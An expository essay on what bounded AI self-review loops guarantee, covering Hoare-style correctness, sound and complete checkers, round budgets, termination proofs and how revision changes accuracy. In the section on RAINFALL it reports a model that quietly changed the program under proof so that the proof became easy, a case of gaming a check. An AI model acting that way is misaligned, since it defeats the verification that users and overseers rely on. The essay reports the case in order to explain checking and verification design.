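# What a bounded AI self-review loop can guarantee about its outputs

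## The review loop and the guarantees one can ask of it

A review loop is a procedure for improving an AI model's output. The model drafts an answer, a reviewer judges the draft, and the model revises it using the reviewer's comments. The cycle repeats until the reviewer passes the answer or a fixed number of rounds, called the budget, runs out. The models are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a prompt. In self-review, the same model writes the answer in one call and reviews it in another. Programmers use review loops to produce code with little supervision, and mathematicians use them to search for proofs.

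Anyone who receives an answer marked "passed" may reasonably ask what the mark guarantees. In the 1960s, computer scientists developed terms for describing such guarantees for ordinary programs, and most of these terms also apply to loops built from language models.

A small programming task will serve as the running example. Someone asks a model to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order. With T standing for the budget, the loop looks like this:

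```
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    if t = 1:  y ← draft(task)
    else:      y ← revise(task, y, comments)
    verdict, comments ← review(task, y)
    if verdict = pass:
        return "accepted", y
return "budget spent"
```

Each round produces one draft and one review, so a run makes at most 2T model calls. A run ends in one of two ways. Either the reviewer passes some draft y and the loop returns it as accepted, or T rounds go by without a pass and the loop reports "budget spent" and returns no answer.

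### From Self-Refine to the agents of 2026

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is one of two papers that gave the loop its familiar form. It used a single model as writer, critic and reviser, with a separate prompt for each job. The loop ran for at most four iterations and could stop sooner if the model's feedback indicated that the work was done. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over a single attempt, but the gains were very uneven. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses went from 25.4% to 74.6%, and accuracy on mathematics problems from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to the reviewing step, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source could indicate that the current answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than 5 points.

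In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) added a memory to the loop. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. This continued until the result passed an evaluator. For programming tasks, the model wrote its own evaluator, a set of at most six unit tests, which are small checks that run the code on a given input and compare the result with an expected one. The share of tasks solved rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar benchmark. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. The tests also rejected correct programs, and 59% of the MBPP programs that failed them were right. Shinn and colleagues listed the lack of "a formal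 guarantee for success" among the method's drawbacks.

By 2026 the loop had become a routine part of coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product of about a million lines without writing any of the code by hand. OpenAI's agent, Codex, reviews its own changes, asks other agents for further reviews, and repeats until all the agent reviewers approve. Human review is optional. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a goal, and after each turn a fresh model reads the conversation and judges the goal met, not yet met, or impossible. This judge cannot run commands or open files, so it depends on the evidence the working model has put into the conversation. A user can limit the run by writing the limit into the goal, and the same judge decides whether the run has reached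 it.

OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* is closer to the pseudocode above. It contains a working program that repairs out-of-date tutorial notebooks, with a default cap of three iterations. Each round executes the repaired notebook and asks a model to score it, and the notebook must pass both checks. The guide gives four reasons to stop a loop in regular use: the output passes, the loop reaches its cap, the feedback stops changing from round to round, or a decision needs a person.

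Mathematics agents follow the same pattern. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, generates, verifies and revises proofs in ordinary language, a workflow that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as a closed loop. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Aletheia solved four open Erdős problems (questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) in a study of 700. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), a prover and a critic exchange drafts until the proof "reads cleanly or a round cap is reached". *ReasFlow* (2026) similarly splits the work between a prover and a verifier, for proofs in applied mathematics, and warns that a finished report may still contain errors and that a human has to evaluate it.

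That warning applies to any loop whose only check is another model's reading of the text. Stating exactly what such a loop lacks requires a definition of "correct".

### What it means for a program to be correct

Correctness is always relative to a specification, a statement precise enough to settle whether any given output is right. For the sorting task, the specification is that, on every finite list, the function returns a list that is in order and contains exactly the input's items. In symbols, if the input is x and the function returns y with entries y₁ to yₙ, then y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, and every value occurs in y as many times as it occurs in x. Both conditions are needed, because a function that always returns the empty list meets the first, and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Repeated items must be kept, so the correct output for [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3], not [1,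 3].

The standard way of tying a program to a specification goes back to two papers of the late 1960s. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart. If every step of the program leads from a true proposition to a true proposition, then whatever the flowchart asserts at the exit must be true when the program gets there. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, recast the idea as a notation for program text. Modern textbooks write it as

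{P} C {Q}

where C is a program, P (the precondition) is an assertion about the state of the machine before C runs, and Q (the postcondition) is an assertion about the state afterwards. Weissenbacher (2024), in lecture slides for a course at TU Wien, reads this "Hoare triple" as follows: if C runs from a state in which P holds, then Q is true in any state in which C may halt. A simple triple is {X = 0} X := X + 1 {X = 1}. The triple for the sorting task is

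{x is a finite list} y := sort(x) {y is in order and contains exactly the items of x}

The words "may halt" in this reading are an important reservation. Hoare stated that a triple describes the results of a program "provided that the program successfully terminates", and that the rules give no basis for proving that it does. Floyd likewise acknowledged that the flowchart method offers "no security against nonterminating loops". A triple therefore expresses only partial correctness, which Hoare called "conditional" correctness, meaning that if the process stops with a result, the result meets the specification. Termination is the separate property that the process always stops. Manna and Waldinger, in a 1976 Stanford report, gave the usual definition of the combination, calling a program totally correct if it both terminates and satisfies its output specification.

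Partial correctness on its own can be worth very little, because a program that never stops is partially correct for every specification. To see why, write the triple out as a claim about all starting states s and all final states s′:

for all s and s′: if P(s) holds, and C started in s can halt in s′, then Q(s′) holds.

If C never halts, no pair of states satisfies the "if" part, so there is no counterexample and the claim is true for any Q, even one that no state satisfies. An endless loop therefore counts as a partially correct sorting function.

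Hoare's rules lead to the same conclusion. The rule for repetition covers a loop that runs a body S for as long as a condition B is true. If P is true before the loop and S preserves P whenever B holds, then P is true and B is false after the loop. If B is always true, the rule implies that B is nevertheless false after the loop, and any postcondition follows from that contradiction. The reasoning is valid because the loop never ends.

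Hoare's example of the method has this gap. His program divides x by y by repeated subtraction, keeping a quotient q and a remainder r, and he proves that at the end x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The theorem has no precondition, and its variables range over the nonnegative integers, so it covers y = 0, where the program subtracts zero from the remainder forever. The theorem is still true because the program never produces a result that could contradict it. Hoare called it a necessary but not sufficient condition for the program's correctness.

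### The loop, and the program that the loop writes

When the task is to write a program, both the review loop and the function it delivers can stop or fail to stop. It is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about the other ("the process finished and the code passed review, so the code works"), so it helps to set the six possible questions side by side.

| | Termination | Partial correctness | Total correctness |
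|---|---|---|---|
| **The review loop** | Does the loop stop on every task? | Is every function that it accepts a correct sorting function? | Does every run stop and deliver a correct sorting function? |
| **The sorting function** | Does the function return on every finite list? | When it returns, is the result in order, with exactly the input's items? | Does it return the properly sorted list for every finite list? |

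Suppose the author submits a function that goes along a list, swaps two neighbours whenever the left one is greater than or equal to the right one, and repeats such passes until a pass makes no swap. This is bubble sort, a standard textbook method, with "greater than or equal to" mistakenly used in place of "greater than". The function works on [3, 1, 2], but it never returns on a list that contains a repeated item. On [2, 2], for example, it swaps the two equal numbers on every pass. Whenever the function does return, the list is in order and contains the original items, because swapping neither adds nor removes any. The function is therefore partially correct but not totally correct.

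A reviewer reading quickly could well pass this function in the first round, and so would any set of tests whose lists contain no repeats. The loop would then terminate promptly but deliver a function that can run forever on a list with repeats. Conversely, a loop without a budget runs forever if its reviewer finds fault with every draft, even if every draft sorts correctly.

Whether the review loop was wrong to accept the faulty bubble sort depends on the specification. It was wrong under the specification above, which requires the function to return on every finite list. If the user had asked only that any list the function returns be in order and contain the right items, accepting it would have been correct, as would accepting a function that does nothing but loop forever. A review loop can guarantee that the programs it writes terminate only if its specification requires them to. The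 budget separately ensures that the review loop itself stops.

### Sound and complete checkers

A reviewer can go wrong by passing a bad output or by rejecting a good one. A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects an output that meets it. Writing S(y) for "y meets the specification":

- sound: if the checker passes y, then S(y);
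- complete: if S(y), then the checker passes y.

Floyd drew the same distinction for the conditions that a proof about a program has to satisfy, calling them "consistent" and "complete". He required consistency and preferred completeness, which is not always possible. The same priority makes sense for a review loop whose user relies on the word "accepted". A consistent but incomplete checker wastes rounds on drafts that were already good, and may use up the budget, but it does not accept a wrong answer.

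A checker is trivially sound if it rejects everything and trivially complete if it accepts everything. Ordinary tests are usually complete but not sound. For example, if the tests are five lists with no repeated items, each paired with its correctly sorted version, every correct sorting function passes, but so does the faulty bubble sort. Tests written by a model may not be complete either, because the model can get an expected output wrong, as happened with the correct MBPP programs that failed Reflexion's tests.

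Nothing in how a language model works guarantees that it will review answers correctly, and how often it errs has to be measured. Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) provide indirect evidence from a recent model in *ATLAS*, where they reran Self-Refine with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On HLE-Verified, a benchmark of very hard questions, a single attempt scored 48%. Self-Refine scored 53% when it could stop early and 58% when it had to keep revising. If every answer at which the loop stopped early had been right, further revision could not have raised the score, so the increase suggests that the loop sometimes stopped at wrong answers. This evidence is modest, because chance could account for part of the five-point gap, and on BabyVision, a visual benchmark, the version that had to keep revising did very slightly worse.

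Programs that check formal proofs are the best-known example of checkers designed to be sound. Lean is a language for writing mathematics and software in which a small program, the kernel, verifies every step of a proof. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes how Gemini drafted a proof about the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau equations and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The kernel then supplied the "final guarantee of correctness that neither model can offer alone".

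### What a budget and a sound checker establish

With these definitions, the central fact about bounded review loops takes three lines.

1. The loop runs at most T rounds, so, provided that each call to the author and the checker returns, it stops.
2. The loop accepts y only if the checker passes y, and a sound checker passes y only if S(y), so every accepted output is correct.
3. The loop delivers a correct output on every run only if, on every run, the author writes one within T rounds and the checker passes it.

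The budget and the soundness of the checker are enough to guarantee lines 1 and 2, so the loop terminates and is partially correct however poor the author is. For example, if the author submits a blank page in every round, the checker rejects it T times and the loop reports "budget spent", which satisfies both lines.

Neither the budget nor soundness can guarantee the condition in line 3, and the difficulty of meeting it varies greatly with the task. Current models easily write correct sorting functions, so a loop with a small budget will nearly always deliver one. For open problems in mathematics, meeting the condition is most of the difficulty. A perfectly sound checker would not have helped Aletheia solve an Erdős problem for which it never wrote a correct proof.

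Completeness also depends on line 3. A sound checker that rejects every correct draft leaves the user with no output, as does an author that never writes a correct one. The checker need not be fully complete, but it must accept at least one of the correct drafts the author produces.

Two triples make the difference between the promises plain:

{any task} LOOP {the loop reports "budget spent", or it accepts a correct y}

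{any task} LOOP {the loop accepts a correct y}

A budget and a sound checker establish both the upper triple and termination. The loop is therefore totally correct with respect to the upper triple's postcondition, which an honest report of failure satisfies. Such a report violates the lower triple's postcondition, so total correctness in that sense depends on the author. A vendor who describes a loop as "guaranteed correct" could mean either, and the difference matters a great deal to a user who needs an answer by a deadline.

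The weaker promise is still useful. Hoare recommended much the same for ordinary programs. Apart from ruling out infinite loops, he thought it probably better to prove conditional correctness and rely on the machine to give a warning if it has to abandon a run at some limit. But the promise holds only if the warning reaches the user, and many loops discard it. Self-Refine returns its latest draft whether the feedback approved it or the iterations ran out. In ATLAS, a coordinating model sends out up to T independent attempts at a problem, and once these are used up, it must answer from whatever it has collected. Always returning an answer is sensible on a benchmark, where a doubtful answer scores at least as well as none. But someone who intends to act on the answer can't tell whether the reviewer approved it.

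*Magenta* (2026), a system that combines a language model's mathematical reasoning with Lean, returns either an answer with a formal statement and a Lean-verified proof, or the word UNCERTIFIED. It has separate budgets for attempts to solve the problem, state the answer formally, and prove the formal statement. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A separate judge decides whether that statement is faithful to the original question, and if the judge wrongly accepts it, the system can return a valid proof that doesn't answer the question.

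## Setting a budget so that the loop stops

Termination is the easiest property of a review loop to guarantee, because it requires only a counter and no assumption about the model's ability. Shrivastava (2026) proved it in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* for a loop in which one model call, the Writer, drafts an answer and another, the Critic, comments on it. This loop can stop when the Critic approves, the drafts stop changing, a quality score stops rising, or the round counter reaches its maximum, T. A user can switch off every rule except the counter.

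The counter t rises by one in every round, and the loop always stops when t reaches T. The loop therefore ends within T rounds for any question and any sequence of drafts, even drafts that an adversary has written to keep it running. Equivalently, the number of rounds left, T − t, is a whole number that falls by one each round and cannot go below zero. The same idea appears below as a way to prove that ordinary programs stop.

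The proof works only if the limit is unconditional, and it is easy to write one that isn't. In Shrivastava's printed listing, the stopping function returns "continue" in round 1 because there is no earlier draft to compare, and it does so before testing the counter. With T = 1, the function therefore never stops the loop. The theorem still holds because the surrounding for-loop also counts to T. A limit that a model enforces is a more serious problem. If the model that judges goals in Claude Code miscounts, for example, the run goes on. The proof therefore covers a counter in ordinary code but not a limit enforced by a model.

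### Time limits on each call

Limiting the number of rounds does not limit the running time, because a single call can hang. Medley and Manolios (2026) describe a similar problem in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, where they asked the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for mathematical formulas. On hard problems, the model sometimes repeated itself. In one case it tried a formula containing the number 3121, noted that it failed, and went on to 3122 and 3123. Such a call ended only when the model had filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. Their loop had an overall time limit, but their pseudocode checks the time only between calls, so it cannot interrupt a call in progress.

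Each call therefore needs its own limit, in seconds or in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If every call stops within L minutes, a run takes at most 2TL minutes plus the loop's overhead. With T = 8 and L = 5, 2TL is 80 minutes. Checkers that are ordinary programs need a limit too, especially if they run the submitted code. Without one, testing the faulty bubble sort from the previous section on [2, 2] would hang the loop.

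A call that times out has to use up a round, because uncounted retries would remove the bound. A review that times out has to count as a rejection, because counting it as a pass would let the loop accept an output that the checker never approved.

### Stopping before the budget runs out

A loop that always runs to its full budget uses as much compute on an easy question as on a hard one. The obvious remedy is to stop when the reviewer approves. Another is to stop when successive drafts barely differ, on the theory that further revision would add nothing.

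Shrivastava compared these rules on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote and critiqued the drafts, and also served as the judge, scoring each draft between 0 and 1. Shrivastava generated six rounds of drafts for each question and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so no rule could benefit from a luckier set. To detect when drafts had stopped changing, the loop converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stopped when the distance between successive embeddings stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

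| Stopping rule | Mean rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | – |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The critic's approval never ended a run early. Stopping when a draft came back unchanged saved 38% of the tokens at about the same score, but a cap of three rounds saved more, so this test gives no reason to prefer that rule to a lower cap. The first draft scored highest of the practical options, though its lead could be due to chance. The next section covers whether another round tends to help.

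The last row of the table is for an "oracle" that picks the draft with the highest judge's score. Its gain of 0.115 suggests that a better draft often existed and that none of the available signals identified it. The figure is probably too high, because the judge's scores are noisy and the highest of several noisy scores will look good even if all the drafts are equally good.

Qin and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in their runs of Self-Refine, which had a cap of eight rounds. The reviewer accepted the first draft on most questions, and the mean number of rounds was between 1.05 and 1.68 on three of the four benchmarks. Shrivastava's reviewer never approved, although the tasks and models were also different. A quick approval may mean that the answer is good or that the reviewer is lenient, and the number of rounds does not show which.

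A loop that stops on approval must also return the approved draft. Shrivastava's printed algorithm checks for approval only after the writer has produced the next draft, and it then returns that next draft, which the critic has not read. This made no difference in the test, because the critic never approved a draft. If a sound checker replaced the critic, returning the unchecked draft would remove the guarantee that the output is correct, since a revision can break a correct answer.

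### Why drafts settle, and why a settled draft can be wrong

An earlier version of Shrivastava's project made a much stronger claim, that the drafts must converge. The argument treated one round of criticism and revision as a function F from drafts to drafts and asserted that F is a contraction. This means that there is some number ρ below 1 such that, for any two drafts x and y,

distance(F(x), F(y)) ≤ ρ × distance(x, y).

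Stefan Banach proved that applying a contraction repeatedly leads to the same fixed point from every starting point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved that such a ρ exists for a language model, and a model's output can vary from one call to the next, so F is not really a function. In the 60-question test, the distances between drafts shrank on average, but they shrank at every step for only about 5% of the questions.

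One can still ask what would follow if revision behaved roughly like a contraction. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, assumed that there is some text x* such that a draft at distance d from it moves, on average, to a distance of at most ρd + σ, where σ allows for randomness. Repeating the step shows that after t rounds the expected distance is at most

ρᵗ × d₀ + σ(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ),

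where d₀ is the starting distance. The drafts therefore approach x* quickly and then wander within about σ/(1 − ρ) of it. Wu, Yu and Yin acknowledge that they have not verified the assumption independently. A direct test would start from several different drafts and measure whether they approach one another.

Drafts do settle in practice, at least short ones. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. They counted an abstract as settled when two successive revisions each changed less than 2% of it, measured by single-character edits, and changed its word count by less than 3%. All 50 settled, after an average of 2.4 revisions at the default setting and 1.4 at temperature 0, which makes the model's output least random.

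An abstract that one revision left unchanged could still change in a later one. At the default setting, 47 abstracts came back from at least one revision exactly as they went in, but the tenth revision left only 28 unchanged, so 19 had changed again. The same happened to four abstracts at temperature 0. If revision were a fixed function, an abstract that came back unchanged once would come back unchanged every time. Medley and Manolios likewise found that their models' output varied at temperature 0 unless they also fixed the random seed.

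More importantly, a settled text need not be correct. A draft y has settled if revise(y) is close to y, which is a fact about the model, and it is correct if S(y) holds, which is a fact about y and the specification. Neither implies the other. If the model does not detect the error in the faulty bubble sort, it will return the function unchanged in every round, and the drafts will have converged on a wrong program. A model can also switch forever between two correct versions of a function because it slightly favors whichever one it was not given.

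The abstracts show the same thing. Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and result. A Gemini model compared ten of the final versions with the originals, rated all ten better, and judged their meaning intact. But if an original abstract contained a false claim, a faithful revision would contain it too. Wu and colleagues state that edit distance does not measure scientific correctness. The most important change can also have a small edit distance, since the correct bubble sort and the faulty one differ by a single character.

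A loop may reasonably stop once its drafts barely change between rounds, because further rounds are unlikely to change much. It should then report that it stopped without the draft passing review.

### How large a budget: the 4/δ theorem

Choosing T well requires some idea of how many rounds the loop will take to succeed. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this in loops where a language model writes code and a formal verifier checks it.

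They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (statements that remain true on every pass through a loop, like P in Hoare's rule for repetition), and having an automatic solver prove the result. In each round, the current stage succeeds with probability δ and the process moves to the next. Otherwise, it repeats the stage. The code is verified once it has passed all four stages.

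Let m be the mean number of rounds that one stage takes. The stage always uses one round, and with probability 1 − δ it is then back where it started, with m more rounds to go on average. So

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ.

Four stages take 4/δ rounds on average. By the theorem, the process also finishes with probability 1 for any δ above zero, because the chance that it is still unfinished shrinks towards zero with more rounds.

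If δ = 0.5, a run takes 8 rounds on average, but 8 is a poor choice of budget. Each round is like the toss of a fair coin, and the run finishes within T rounds if at least four of the T tosses are heads. Of the 256 sequences of eight tosses, 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93 contain three heads or fewer, so only 64% of runs finish within a budget of 8. Doubling the budget to 16 raises this to 98.9%.

| Budget T | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
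|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that finish, if δ = 0.5 | 6% | 64% | 93% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

These figures come from counting coin tosses directly, which is safer than using the paper's formula for timeouts. Dantas and colleagues bound the chance of needing more than k rounds by α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α is a constant derived from the norm (a measure of size) of a matrix. For δ = 0.5, α is at most 8 under the usual norms, so the formula gives a chance of no more than 1 in 8,192 of needing more than 16 rounds, but the true chance is about 1 in 94. The proof leaves out the number of ways to spread up to three successes over k rounds, which grows with the cube of k.

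The paper gives a second "exact" formula for the mean, (4 − 3δ)/δ, and a later version keeps it. The formula cannot be right for this process. When δ = 1, every stage succeeds at the first attempt, so the four stages take four rounds, but the formula gives one.

Dantas and colleagues tested the theorem in 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. In each trial, a program drew four random waiting times from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up. The results matched 4/δ closely, which confirms the arithmetic. But the trials used no language model or verifier, so they don't show whether real loops behave this way.

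The theorem assumes that δ is above zero for every task, meaning that the model can always succeed eventually. There are good reasons to doubt this. Dantas and colleagues support the assumption with published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88, but those rates are averages over many tasks. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 0.5, for which the theorem predicts a mean of 8 rounds, but half the tasks finish in 4 rounds and the other half never finish, however large the budget.

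The theorem also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier failures, which is not true of a model that tries 3121, 3122 and 3123 in turn. It doesn't allow the process to move backwards either, although a solver often fails because the code is wrong and the model has to rewrite it. The formula is best used as a rough guide for tasks that resemble ones the model has already solved, while the round limit doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

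### Whether the delivered program stops

A budget stops the review loop, but it has no effect on the program that the loop delivers. Suppose the author submits the following version of quicksort, a standard method that splits a list into smaller and larger items and sorts each part separately:

```
sort(x):
    if x has fewer than two items: return x
    p    ← the larger of the first two items of x
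    low  ← the items of x that are less than p
    high ← the items of x that are greater than or equal to p
    return sort(low) followed by sort(high)
```

On [3, 1, 2], p is 3, and the function then sorts [1, 2] and [3], which is correct. On [2, 2], p is 2, low is empty, and high is [2, 2] again. The function calls itself on the same list forever or, on a real computer, until memory runs out. Any list with a repeated item eventually causes this, because equal items always end up in the same part.

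A reviewer can't detect every such error, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If such an algorithm H existed, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs H to determine whether p halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, D halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D. Rice's theorem, which a later section discusses, extends the result to all non-trivial properties of what programs compute.

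Turing's result allows proofs that particular programs stop, but it means that any termination checker that is sound and always gives a verdict will fail to approve some programs that do stop.

The usual proof uses a ranking function, which assigns each state of the program a whole number that is never negative while the program continues and falls at every step. Since a whole number cannot keep falling without going below zero, the program must stop. For quicksort, the natural candidate is the length of the list. It falls whenever the first two items differ, because each part then gets at least one item. It does not fall on [2, 2], so the proof fails on the same input that exposes the error. The fix is to split the list into items less than p, equal to p and greater than p, and to sort only the first and last parts. Both are shorter than x because neither contains p.

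Finding a ranking function can take more ingenuity. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give this example:

```
while x > 0:
    x ← x − y
    y ← y + 1
```

If y starts below zero, x rises for a while before it falls. No function of the form ax + by + c works. It would fall by ay − b on each pass, and if a is not zero, this is negative for some values of y. If a is zero, then b has to be negative, and the function itself drops below zero once y is large enough. Li and colleagues instead use a proof in two phases, in which −y falls until y is positive and x falls from then on. Medley and Manolios discuss nearly the same loop with the sign of y reversed, and their solution carries over. The single quantity (y − 1)² + 2x falls by exactly 1 on every pass, as it does here from x = 3 and y = −2:

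| Pass | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| y | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (y − 1)² + 2x | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Inventing such a quantity is hard, but checking it takes a line of algebra. This suits a language model, which can guess freely as long as a sound checker tests its guesses. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, introduces LIFT, a system that prompts a model for a safe upper estimate of how many times a loop can run. In the example above, 15 would do, although the loop runs only 6 times. A formal procedure then tests the estimate, and if the test fails, LIFT analyses the failure and prompts the model again. It proved termination for 152 of 171 benchmark programs. A bound on the number of passes works like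 the budget of a review loop, because the number of passes left is a ranking function.

Li and colleagues' system, RAINFALL, prompts the model for the ranking function itself, written as assertions inside the program. It proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than the winner of the termination category in the 2026 software verification competition SV-COMP. In one run on the loop above, the model replaced x − y with x − 1, which made the proof easy but changed the program. RAINFALL therefore compares the code with the original before checking the proof. In another attempt, the model proposed x − 2 for the second phase, and the verifier returned a counterexample, x = 1 and y = 1, which the model used to find the correct answer. The proofs assume that integers never overflow, so they do not cover such failures on a real machine.

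A model's unsupported opinion about whether a program terminates is often right too. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,328 programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, and GPT-5 would have come second among the competition's tools. For programs that can run forever, the models also had to describe an endless run that a separate tool could confirm. Only 41% of GPT-5's correct verdicts on these programs came with a valid description. Newer models may well do better, but a correct verdict will still not be the same as a checkable one, and a review loop that promises terminating programs needs verdicts it can check.

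### What to return when the budget is spent

When RAINFALL finds a proof, it returns "Terminate" and the annotated program, which anyone can recheck. If its budget runs out first, it returns "Unknown". This is a good model for other review loops. The loop of Medley and Manolios returns "false" when its budget runs out. A careless caller could take this to mean that the function runs forever, but it means only that the loop found no proof in time.

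A review loop that has used up its budget should report that fact in a form the caller cannot overlook. It may also return the last draft and the reviewer's objections, which often help a person who takes over, as long as it labels the draft as not accepted. Shrivastava's loop similarly returns the reason for stopping along with the draft. The caller still has to treat the reasons differently, because only an approval means that a reviewer passed the work.

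A loop that returns its last draft without a label when the budget runs out, as Self-Refine does, loses partial correctness, because the checker has just rejected that draft. If the checker is complete as well as sound, the draft is wrong. With δ = 0.5 and a budget of 8, the process in the 4/δ theorem runs out of rounds 36% of the time, and such a loop would then deliver an unverified program, however good the verifier.

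How often a loop should admit failure depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In SV-COMP, a correct verdict that a program terminates earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" scores zero. Answering "terminates" therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. Sultan and colleagues sampled ten verdicts for each program and answered "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts agreed. With this rule, the score of Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker models in the study, rose from 225 to 2,895.

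## Deciding whether another round of revision will help

A budget limits how many revisions a loop can make, but a revision can still make a draft worse. In the bubble sort from the first section, changing one comparison fixes the faulty function, and the opposite change breaks a correct one. Whether revision helps depends on how often the model fixes wrong drafts, how often it breaks correct ones, and how many drafts were correct to begin with.

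### What one revision does to accuracy

Suppose that a share p of the drafts is correct. A revision turns a share c of the wrong drafts into right ones (the correction rate) and a share γ of the right drafts into wrong ones (the corruption rate). Wrong drafts make up 1 − p of the total, so corrections add (1 − p)c to the accuracy and corruptions subtract pγ:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ.

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of tasks on which someone has counted both kinds of change. Accuracy rises if the first term is larger than the second, which means

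c > γ × p/(1 − p).

The multiplier p/(1 − p) rises quickly with accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%, as Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils 2% of its right answers has to repair 38% of its wrong ones to break even. If it spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers, even repairing every error would not be enough. Liu and Meng independently derived the same threshold in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*.

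In a loop that doesn't revise approved drafts, c and γ describe the combined effect of review and revision. A wrong draft that the reviewer approves counts as uncorrected, and a correct draft is spoiled only if the reviewer rejects it and the revision then makes it wrong.

### What repeated revision leads to

If the two rates are the same in every round, the accuracy after round t follows from the accuracy after the round before:

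pₜ = (1 − γ)pₜ₋₁ + c(1 − pₜ₋₁) = c + (1 − c − γ)pₜ₋₁.

Accuracy stops changing at the value p* where gains and losses cancel, (1 − p*)c = p*γ, which gives p* = c/(c + γ). Subtracting p* from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − c − γ, so

pₜ = p* + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(p₀ − p*).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published this formula in a slightly different notation. The starting accuracy p₀ has no effect on the limit. With c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%, and two models with these rates but different starting points move towards it from opposite sides:

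| Rounds of revision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 80% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 84.1% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Starts at 90% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 85.9% | 85.7% |

The limit is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for models that start below it. The break-even condition, c > γp/(1 − p), holds exactly when p is below this limit, c/(c + γ). Individual answers keep changing even at the limit. In this example, each round still makes about 4.3% of all answers wrong and corrects as many others.

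Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round for eight models, and the predicted curve closely matched the results of five actual rounds. They also gave Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, sets of starting answers ranging from 0% to 100% correct, and its accuracy ended up at the same value each time.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the rates stay constant. Like δ in the 4/δ theorem, c is an average that can include errors the model will never repair, so it may fall once the repairable ones are gone. The corruption rate can also change. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in open-ended answers, wrong changes became more frequent as revisions accumulated, and that accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the next round than later ones.

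### What experiments found

The best-known evidence against self-revision comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They had each model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again using the review, without any outside indication of whether the answer was right. On 200 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 got 191 right at first, 183 after one round and 178 after two. When they used the known answers to stop the loop at a correct one, it got 195 right. That procedure can't spoil a right answer, but it requires having the correct answers already, which leaves little need for the model.

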